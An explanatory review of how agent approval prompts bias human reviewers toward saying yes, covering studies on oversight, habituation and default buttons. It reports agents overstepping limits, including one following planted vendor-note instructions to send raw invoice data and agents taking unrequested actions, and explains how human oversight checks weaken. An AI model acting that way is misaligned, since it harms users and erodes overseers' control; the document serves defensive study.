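# How approval screens push reviewers to say yes to AI agents, and how to make refusal equally available

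## What is a reviewer asked to decide, and how is a biased decision recognised?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools to do things such as read and send email, edit files, make payments or run commands on a computer. Some of these steps can cause harm or be hard to undo, so most agent products ask a person for permission before taking at least some of them. The screen or message that asks for permission is called an approval prompt. The person who answers it is the reviewer, who is often also the user who gave the agent its task.

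An approval prompt is a safeguard only if the reviewer can tell a bad request from a good one and can refuse the bad one. The prompt's design affects both abilities, and it can also make the reviewer more likely to say yes for reasons unrelated to the requested action.

### One request, from proposal to execution

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that looks harmless on screen. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor note containing planted instructions and follows them, copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then proposes to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the action is forbidden because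 of where the file's contents came from.

At this point nothing has left the user's machine. The proposal is a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and the values to use with it, and software between the agent and the tool can hold it back. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a checkpoint for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. The checkpoint uses rules marked "allow", "never" or "ask" to forward the call, block it or put it to a person. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If no rule matches, or the model that sorts the tools into categories has low confidence, the call goes to a person.

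Approval then releases the call, and should release only the call the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient on the screen, and check again if any of them changes. After a refusal, the email stays unsent, and the agent may stop, look for another way to act or ask again. The reviewer has to judge whether the action, given everything that has already happened, does something the user ruled out, which is harder than the prompt makes it look.

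### What prompts contain, and what current products display

Two surveys describe how AI agents ask people for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogues 21 production systems as of April, mostly from public documentation, and finds that 15 pause for a person's approval while the agent is running. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and reports hands-on tests, run in May and June, of five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT in chat mode and agent mode. The products change monthly, so these findings may date quickly.

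A prompt usually opens with a plain description of the action, such as "Send report to auditor". It may then list the arguments, which are the exact values the tool will use, like the address, subject line and attachment. Products differ in how much of this they show. Wang and colleagues found the barest prompts in ChatGPT Actions and in the default setting of Manus, a general-purpose agent, where the reviewer sees little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code, a coding agent, shows the raw command by default, which most non-programmers cannot judge. For file edits, it shows a before-and-after comparison, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that expands into detail. But the richest displays appear with less common kinds of request, and most production prompts show one raw command on a single line.

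Some prompts also give reasons, which can favour approval or refusal. Prompts in the command-line agent Gemini CLI and in Microsoft's agent framework explain why an action is risky. An agent's own account of why the step is necessary favours approval.

The options are the answers a reviewer can choose from, at minimum allow and deny. According to Wang and colleagues, the most common arrangement in production also lets the reviewer make an answer permanent or extend it to the rest of the session. Every example they give extends an approval, either permanently ("always allow") or for the session, and none extends a refusal. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit the action's parameters before approving, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plan. Either feature would help in the auditor case, because the reviewer's best answer is probably "send it, but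 with the totals only", which a yes-or-no prompt doesn't allow.

"Always allow" sets the scope of a permission. A standing permission covers future actions as well as the one on the screen, so a reviewer who clicks it for report.csv may also be approving attachments that do not yet exist. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that support narrowing such permissions after they are granted: OpenClaw and the administrator policy in the code editor Cursor. Michael and Roesner rate commercial agents better than the research proposals at letting users change permissions later, but in Claude Cowork they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access when a user reopened them.

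A prompt can also have a time limit. It then needs an expiry rule, which determines whether the system proceeds, refuses or waits if no one answers in time. It is hard to say how common time limits are. Wang and colleagues sort approval prompts along six dimensions, none of which is time.

Claude's chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". In hands-on tests, Michael and Roesner found a failure that documentation would not have shown. With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking anyone, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or deny its actions. Wang and colleagues write that all 21 systems they examined keep humans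 in the security loop. That may be true of each product as a whole, but it evidently isn't true of every mode.

### Which conditions of oversight a screen can remove

The European Union's AI Act demands effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what "effective" would have to mean, taking the reduction of risk as the purpose. Their answer has four conditions, all of them necessary:

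- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and the action that would avert it. Perfect knowledge is not required.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide for any available course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests.

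Sterz and colleagues base this conceptual argument on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility and on work psychology, and do not test it in an experiment. It is still a useful checklist for a prompt, because an interface can completely remove the first two conditions. The reviewer has no causal power if the prompt has no way to refuse, if the system ignores the refusal, or if the expiry rule sends the file before anyone could realistically answer. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. The "Needs approval" setting was close to a pseudo-option for the person whose agent drafted the email anyway. The reviewer lacks epistemic access when the prompt shows the name report.csv but hides where the rows came from.

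The other two conditions, self-control and intentions, depend more on the person and the job, though a screen can weaken them. A stream of near-identical prompts erodes self-control by causing approval fatigue, a loss of attention. Role conflicts undermine intentions, and a reviewer who is also the user has such a conflict because they want the invoices done. Sterz and colleagues also point out that overseers may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it and know that an override means filing a report. A prompt that requires a written justification for "no" but not for "yes" would plausibly have the same effect.

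This scheme misses most of the design features that worry researchers. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. A faint grey "Decline" link under a large blue "Approve" button is a real option because it works, the reviewer can see it, and nothing prevents a click. Such a screen may meet all four conditions and still make reviewers more likely to approve. Detecting that bias takes a different kind of evidence.

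### Pressure, good reasons and plain mistakes

A pressure feature, such as the blue button, is a part of the prompt's design that raises approval without giving a better reason to approve. If the prompt instead included the line "This file contains twelve totals and no invoice rows", with a link to the contents, approval would also rise. That rise would be justified if the line is true, because it bears directly on what the user forbade.

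What counts as a good reason to approve an action depends on what reviewers are trying to protect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a follow-up survey, reports that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can find out afterwards what happened. Information on any of these can be a good reason to approve or refuse. For example, nobody can reliably recall an email to an outside auditor, which counts against approving it.

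One rough way to tell a reason from pressure is to imagine the same screen with the opposite facts. An accurate system would not show the line about totals above a file full of raw rows, but the blue button would look the same above either file. An agent's fluent assurance that the attachment is safe has the form of a reason, but if the agent writes equally well about both files, the assurance carries no more information than the button's colour.

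The nearest established term to "pressure feature" is "dark pattern". *AI Watchdog* (2026) defines dark patterns as manipulative interface designs, such as pre-checked boxes and countdown timers, that exploit mental shortcuts to steer users against their interests. "Pressure feature" is broader because it requires no manipulative intent. A product team may highlight "Approve" because most requests are fine and the highlight saves time. The same paper cites evidence that users who recognise manipulative design still report that it influenced them, so asking reviewers to watch for such features offers limited protection.

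Reviewers also make mistakes that the screen didn't cause. Even with a neutral screen, all the facts and plenty of time, a reviewer can misread a column heading and approve the wrong file or refuse a harmless one. A single bad approval is therefore weak evidence that a screen is biased. Comparing many decisions on the same requests across two screens gives stronger evidence.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People often confuse it with pressure or simple misreading. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, the use of an automated aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer shows automation bias if a log on the same screen records that report.csv came from raw rows, and the reviewer approves anyway because the agent has been right all week. If the prompt never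 displayed the log, the same approval is a failure of epistemic access. The bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to spend attention elsewhere, and a long run without mishap can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". It can occur without manipulative design, but a prompt that puts the agent's recommendation first and the log behind a link makes it easier to fall into.

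### Two approval rates

Comparing screens takes at least two numbers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unacceptable actions that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable actions that they approve. Hossain and colleagues report both because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate by making people reject everything.

Both rates can be calculated only after someone has decided which actions are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues count an action as unsafe if it violates the restriction the user stated. Yan counts actions outside the user's original request, which the agent in that study starts on its own, without an attacker. A reviewer could do well by one standard and badly by the other, so unsafe approval rates from different experiments are not directly comparable.

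Even as a pair, the rates mix reviewers' ability to tell unsafe requests from acceptable ones with their readiness to say no. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection, and lists poorly designed interfaces and presentation times that are too short among the reasons people miss relevant cues.

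The model assumes that every request arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Unsafe requests arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Let H be the share of unsafe actions refused, which is one minus the unsafe approval rate, and F the share of acceptable actions refused, which is one minus the legitimate approval rate. Then

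d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is about 1, z(15.9%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. Sensitivity, d', measures how well a reviewer can tell the two kinds of request apart, and is zero when the reviewer cannot do so at all. The criterion, c, measures where the reviewer's threshold for refusal lies. When c is zero, reviewers wrongly approve and wrongly refuse at equal rates. A higher value means they need more suspicion before they refuse, so they lean more towards approval.

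In an invented test, reviewers see 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 acceptable requests. On screen A, where both buttons look alike, they refuse 841 of the unsafe requests and 159 of the acceptable ones, which gives d' = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. Screen B shows the same facts but highlights "Approve", and reviewers refuse 500 unsafe requests and 23 acceptable ones, which gives d' = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = 1. Reviewers tell the requests apart equally well on both screens, but the approval rate for unsafe requests rises from 15.9% on screen A to 50% on screen B. The approval rate for acceptable requests also rises, from 84.1% to 97.7%, so a company that tracked only that rate would conclude that screen B was better.

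A high criterion can be reasonable. If one request in a thousand is unsafe and each wrong refusal wastes an hour of work, a sensible reviewer approves readily. A rise in c between two screens points to pressure when the facts on display, the mix of requests and the consequences of mistakes have all stayed the same. Pressure can also affect d', since a timer that cuts reading short may leave reviewers knowing less about what they are approving.

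By the same arithmetic, a screen that makes people refuse almost everything is no improvement. Suppose reviewers turn down 99% of unsafe requests and 99% of acceptable ones. The unsafe approval rate is only 1%, but z(H) and z(F) are equal, so d' is zero and the reviewers aren't distinguishing unsafe requests from acceptable ones at all. The agent would also be nearly useless, and its user would have good reason to switch the prompts off. Some products make this easy. Wang and colleagues list a "YOLO mode" in GitHub's command-line agent that skips all approvals.

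Real results seldom separate as neatly as the invented ones. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each, and gave every volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last two columns below apply the formulas to their pooled counts.

| Screen | Unsafe approved | Acceptable approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
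| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Arguments, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Sensitivity rises down the table and the lean towards approval shrinks, so part of the fall in unsafe approvals comes from general caution. Under the model's assumptions, if reviewers using the first screen had kept the same sensitivity but refused as many acceptable requests as those using the last screen, they would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. Caution alone would therefore explain about 12 of the 31 percentage points, and higher sensitivity the rest. These figures are rough because pooling blurs differences between people and the groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Half the requests in their study were unsafe,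 which is far from ordinary use, and they expect habituation to become the main danger once violations are rare.

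## How often do people approve, and what does repetition do to their judgement?

Reviewers approve most of what AI agents ask of them. According to Anthropic's 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, but careful reviewers would also approve most prompts if the agent rarely did anything wrong.

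### What a 93% approval rate leaves open

The overall approval rate depends on three quantities:

overall approval rate = p × L + (1 − p) × U

Here p is the share of requests that are acceptable, L is the legitimate approval rate and U is the unsafe approval rate. If p is 95%, a perfect reviewer, with L at 100% and U at zero, approves 95% of all requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users do.

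Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, and each approves 930. The first refuses all 50 unsafe requests and, out of excess caution, 20 acceptable ones. The second refuses 70 at random without reading the prompts, which on average stops three or four unsafe requests and lets about 46 run. Anthropic's article gives no value for p, so the 93% could come from users like either reviewer.

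Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a higher approval rate for permission prompts, 97%, and says that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. The contrast does show that users are willing to say no to this agent. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files, so p may simply be lower for plans. The 97% also leaves out people who no longer see prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

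To measure U, researchers need requests they know are unsafe. For the same article, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. This is a seeded test, in which a request with a known correct answer appears among ordinary ones. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%.

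Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3% of them, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, the signal detection formulas give a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. Those values would mean the testers were poor at telling harmful commands from harmless ones and strongly inclined to approve.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than people at work. But the artificial setting probably doesn't fully explain such a high miss rate. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly.

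### Fewer prompts, weaker protection

If too many prompts are the problem, asking less often should help. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions over a day of email, airport travel and trip planning. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request. They included buying travel insurance for $12, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

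Yan compared three permission designs:

- Approval of every action: participants allowed or denied all 18.
- Model review: a language model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the request.
- Standing rules: before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

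The table shows what happened to the seven overreaching actions. The last column counts actions that ran without a prompt under an "allow" rule as carried out, and those that a "never" rule blocked as not carried out.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | All overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 40.3% |
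| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% (133 of 199) | 60.4% (148 of 245) |

Standing rules cut the prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but people who used them let through the most overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and for their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

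The rules people wrote explain much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a prompt, and participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, 133 went ahead because a person allowed them. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone how an assistant should handle similar cases. Participants in this group later saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions of a kind they had said it should never take, and approved 24.

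Most of the prompts that disappeared were harmless. Each person saw about seven fewer, and five of those concerned the required actions outside the four categories. Prompts about overreach fell only from 7 to 5.7 per person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulates approval policies under assumed levels of fatigue, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Many of them did matter in Yan's experiment, where 199 of the 381 prompts that people saw under standing rules concerned overreach, but removing the harmless prompts did not make people refuse the others.

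The approval rates at the prompt (40.3%, 46.1% and 66.8%) need more caution than the overall result. Yan labels that comparison exploratory, and the groups answered different sets of prompts. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, while people with standing rules saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Ten of them chose "never" for private information, so they never saw the prompt about the assistant reading their messages. Those who did see it were probably more permissive, which would raise the approval rate even if writing rules changed nobody's judgement.

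The last column of the table avoids this problem because it counts every overreaching action for every participant. In that column, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action is 20 points, compared with 26 points at the prompt, so self-selection probably accounts for only a minority of the gap.

The cause of the rest is unknown because the designs differ in several ways at once. The assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, but the result was similar among the 94 participants from the initial randomised sample. Some participants may also have disagreed with Yan about which actions were overreach. At least 84% in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counts as overreach but many people would call helpful. Without that action, the three approval rates fall to about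 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order.

The experiment is a poor test of fatigue because it took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences. The group with the most prompts approved the least overreach, but eighteen prompts may be too few to reduce anyone's attention.

### What reports of damaged files add

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action ran without anyone reviewing it, typically because the user had switched all prompts off. In 31 (a few reports involved both problems), the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine on a prompt, but approving it authorises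 whatever code the script contains.

Such reports show how review can fail but not how often it does. The 105 cases are 36% of the reports, not 36% of approvals, sessions or accidents. Zhong and colleagues found 205 of the reports among issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, which people file when something has gone wrong. Hardly anyone would file one about a refusal that prevented damage or a thousand approvals that turned out fine. Some users never learn that an agent leaked their credentials, so they can't report it. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

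User review was also seldom the only cause. Zhong and colleagues trace 168 of the reports partly to the model and 218 partly to the software around it. The 80 cases of automatic approval are not evidence of how attentively people read prompts, because nobody was reading them. Zhong and colleagues attribute these cases to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but public reports are weak evidence of why people switched the prompts off.

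### How repetition dulls attention

Research on computer security warnings gives more direct evidence of habituation, a decreased response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with further ones. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, used brain scans and eye tracking and found the same pattern over a five-day working week.

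Less attention led to less caution. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which people became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings over three weeks. The decline was much slower when the warning's appearance changed each time. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues also report that attention recovered somewhat from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

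These findings apply only partly to agent prompts. They make it likely that reviewers stop looking closely at a box they have seen many times. But neither close attention nor a new colour scheme helps if the command is obscure or the prompt leaves out a fact the reviewer needs to judge it.

There is little direct evidence on how repetition affects people's judgement when they approve agents' actions. In Anthropic's seeded test, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of repetition.

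*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 real reviews of agent-written pull requests over about seven months in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone reviews before it is added. The study included 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

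Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserve more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped inspecting the code as closely. Yu and colleagues favour the last, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better agents would produce the same pattern, since good code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out better agents as the explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which analyses the same dataset, describes the shift in approvals as possibly small, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

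Similar doubts apply to individual users. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval is not in itself a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Fewer approvals of single steps do not necessarily mean less supervision, either. An Anthropic study of Claude Code, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, found that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved their attention from the approval prompts to the work as a whole. Some may simply have changed a default they never liked, as Anthropic suggests in the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

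### Attention as a limited budget

If each prompt uses up some attention, a system can ask too often for its own good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A reviewer who has already answered ℓ prompts catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts they can answer before their reliability starts to fall. Each further prompt lowers reliability by the slope s, which Turan sets at 0.02, until it reaches the floor r_min of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action through the 25th prompt, half of them after 50 prompts, and one in five after 65 or more.

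Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Software gives each action a risk score and sends those at or above a threshold to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, and a low one produces so many prompts that the reviewer misses more of them. The best setting lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
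|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewers are simulated. Turan assumed the shape of the curve rather than fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The labels are also contestable, because one person decided which actions were dangerous, and three language models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately on the same actions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

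Two of the assumptions also fit the human evidence poorly. The reviewer in Turan's model starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so a long run of prompts can't explain most of their failures. The model also leaves out recovery, although the research on warnings found some overnight. It is a reasonable argument for not prompting people about trivial actions, but designers can't use it to work out how many prompts a day are too many.

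### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Turan's reviewer tires within a session, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage can last longer. They sum up their claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start with users who review their own agents and must judge plans, tool calls and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they practise the underlying task less and lose track of what the agent is doing.

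Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do by itself, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are when it fails. The cases that most need a person are rare and difficult, so the lack of practice affects them most.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise a possible feedback loop as a concern, though they do not measure it. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training will favour more of these, which would make careful review even less likely.

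Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and the evidence for its central claim is uneven. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and some of it consists of developers' own accounts. A person might write worse after a year with an AI assistant and still notice that an email has the wrong recipient. To show that approving agent actions causes lasting harm to judgement, a study would need to test the same reviewers over months and compare them with similar people who did the work themselves. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they tracked approvals and comments and did not test anyone's skill.

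Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between the tools is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Nobody has yet followed reviewers for long enough to find out whether they improve with practice.

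Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, probably won't fully solve the problem, though Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of them. A tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead an alert one. An interface also can't shorten someone's shift or give them the expertise to judge what they see. These limits still leave open how much improved tools could help. In a small, short experiment by Hossain and colleagues, there were fewer unsafe approvals when the same facts were better arranged.

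The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also question the usual approach to alignment, which is to train systems on people's preferences, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. An approval is therefore a safe training signal only if someone separately checks that the reviewer was paying attention.

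## Do default buttons and unequal effort raise approval?

A reviewer who has stopped reading closely tends to give whichever answer takes the least effort, and the layout of the prompt determines which answer that is. The best evidence comes from experiments on cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to agree to tracking. Moving the refusal button off the first screen raised agreement by more than 20 percentage points in one study, while changing a button's colour often had little effect.

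### Five ways to favour "Approve"

Suppose an agent asks to email report.csv to an outside auditor. A designer could favour approval in five ways without changing a word of the description:

- Preselected option: "Approve" is already selected when the prompt opens, so the reviewer only has to confirm it.
- Visually dominant button: "Approve" is large and blue and "Decline" is small and grey, though each takes one click.
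- Single accept key: pressing Enter approves the request, while refusing takes several keystrokes or a mouse.
- Extra work to refuse: the reviewer has to open a menu, type a reason or confirm the refusal a second time.
- Standing permission: "Always allow" sits beside "Allow once", and one click on it covers later emails too.

If "Approve" is preselected and Enter confirms the selection, a reviewer can approve without looking at the options. People also press Enter out of habit when they finish typing a message, so a reviewer can approve by accident if the prompt opens just before they press it.

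Unlike the other four, a standing permission mostly affects actions the agent has not yet proposed. Suppose an agent will propose 200 more emails, four of which break the user's restrictions, and the reviewer approves half of all unsafe emails when prompted. If every email needs approval, two unsafe ones go out, but if the reviewer clicks "Always allow" once, all four do. The approval rate at the prompt would not reveal this change, because these emails no longer produce prompts. The reviewer also avoids 200 interruptions, which makes the permission worthwhile if the worst possible email would only be embarrassing.

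### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually explain default effects in three ways: the default takes less effort, it looks like a recommendation, and it becomes the reference point for judging the alternative. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about approval prompts.

If effort is the cause, the lean towards approval should grow with each extra step that refusal requires and with the number of prompts a reviewer has already answered. It should disappear when both answers take one keystroke. A reviewer who has noticed raw invoice rows in report.csv will probably make the extra click to stop the email, but one with only a vague doubt may not. Extra effort therefore raises the criterion, c, which is the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before refusing.

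A preselected answer can also look like advice from whoever designed the screen, and making both answers equally quick would not remove that effect. It should be strongest among reviewers who can't judge the action themselves, such as a non-programmer looking at a raw command. It should be weaker among people who distrust the designer, and it should fade once reviewers notice that "Approve" is selected whatever the agent proposes. Website visitors have good reason to doubt a site's advice about tracking, but people who chose an agent and gave it their invoices may trust its defaults more.

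On the reference-point account, people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and what counts as a loss depends on what they take to be the normal course of events. Before approval, the email is unsent, and refusing keeps it that way, which should favour refusal. But a reviewer halfway through a 12-step task may treat the finished task as the normal outcome and see refusal as giving it up. On this account, buttons labelled "Continue" and "Stop the task" should draw more approvals than buttons labelled "Send this email" and "Don't send", even if both buttons look the same and neither is preselected.

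### What happens when the refusal button moves

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested what happens when refusing takes more steps than agreeing. They used a browser extension to add consent pop-ups to the websites that 40 people in the United States visited in daily life. One of their two experiments compared pop-ups that had "Accept all" and "Reject all" on the first page with pop-ups that had only "Accept all" there, so people had to open another page to refuse. Each participant saw every version four times.

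Removing "Reject all" from the first page of the pop-up raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) and by 23.1 points when it was a banner that left the site usable. Blocking the site made no difference to acceptance among people who answered, but people ignored the banner 3.6 times as often as the blocking pop-up.

Effort explains only part of this. Across both experiments, 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page, and some participants said afterwards that the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second page. They may not have known they had a choice. An agent prompt could have the same problem if the only way to refuse is an unlabelled Escape key, because reviewers who don't know about the key can't use it, even though pressing it takes no more effort than approving.

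The second experiment added more detailed choices to the first page. Listing the purposes of the tracking beside the "Accept all" and "Reject all" buttons lowered acceptance by 8.8 points, and listing the companies involved lowered it by 20.0. People consented to a specific selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of the whole study's 1,280 answers. The lists may have led people to refuse by showing them how many companies wanted their data.

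Nouwens and colleagues recruited participants mainly through a computer science mailing list, and most were young and had degrees. They dropped eight of the 48 people who finished because those eight said being in a study had affected their answers. With so few participants, the result needed checking on other people.

### A failed replication and a field experiment

The first test seemed to show that default buttons and unequal effort do not raise approval. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, asked 228 people in the United Kingdom for their first impressions of eight news websites, each with a consent request. The requests covered every combination of three design features: a preselected "Agree", a blue "Agree" button, and a "Manage options" button that people had to click before they could refuse. None of the three had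 a clear effect. Participants agreed to 93.8% of the requests, and only 4% of participants changed their answer between sites.

With agreement that high, the experiment could hardly detect an effect. If a design doubles the odds of agreeing, someone who already agrees 93.8% of the time will agree 96.8% of the time, a gain of three points. The estimates were also very imprecise. Hiding the refusal option multiplied the odds of agreeing by an estimated factor of about 2.5, but the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a very large increase.

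Approval rates for agents' actions also have little room to rise. Claude Code's users already accept 93% or more of its permission prompts, so a preselected "Approve" might barely change the overall rate. Yet if reviewers had been approving half of the unsafe requests, the same doubling of the odds would raise that share to 67%. Because unsafe requests are rare, this increase would have little effect on the overall rate.

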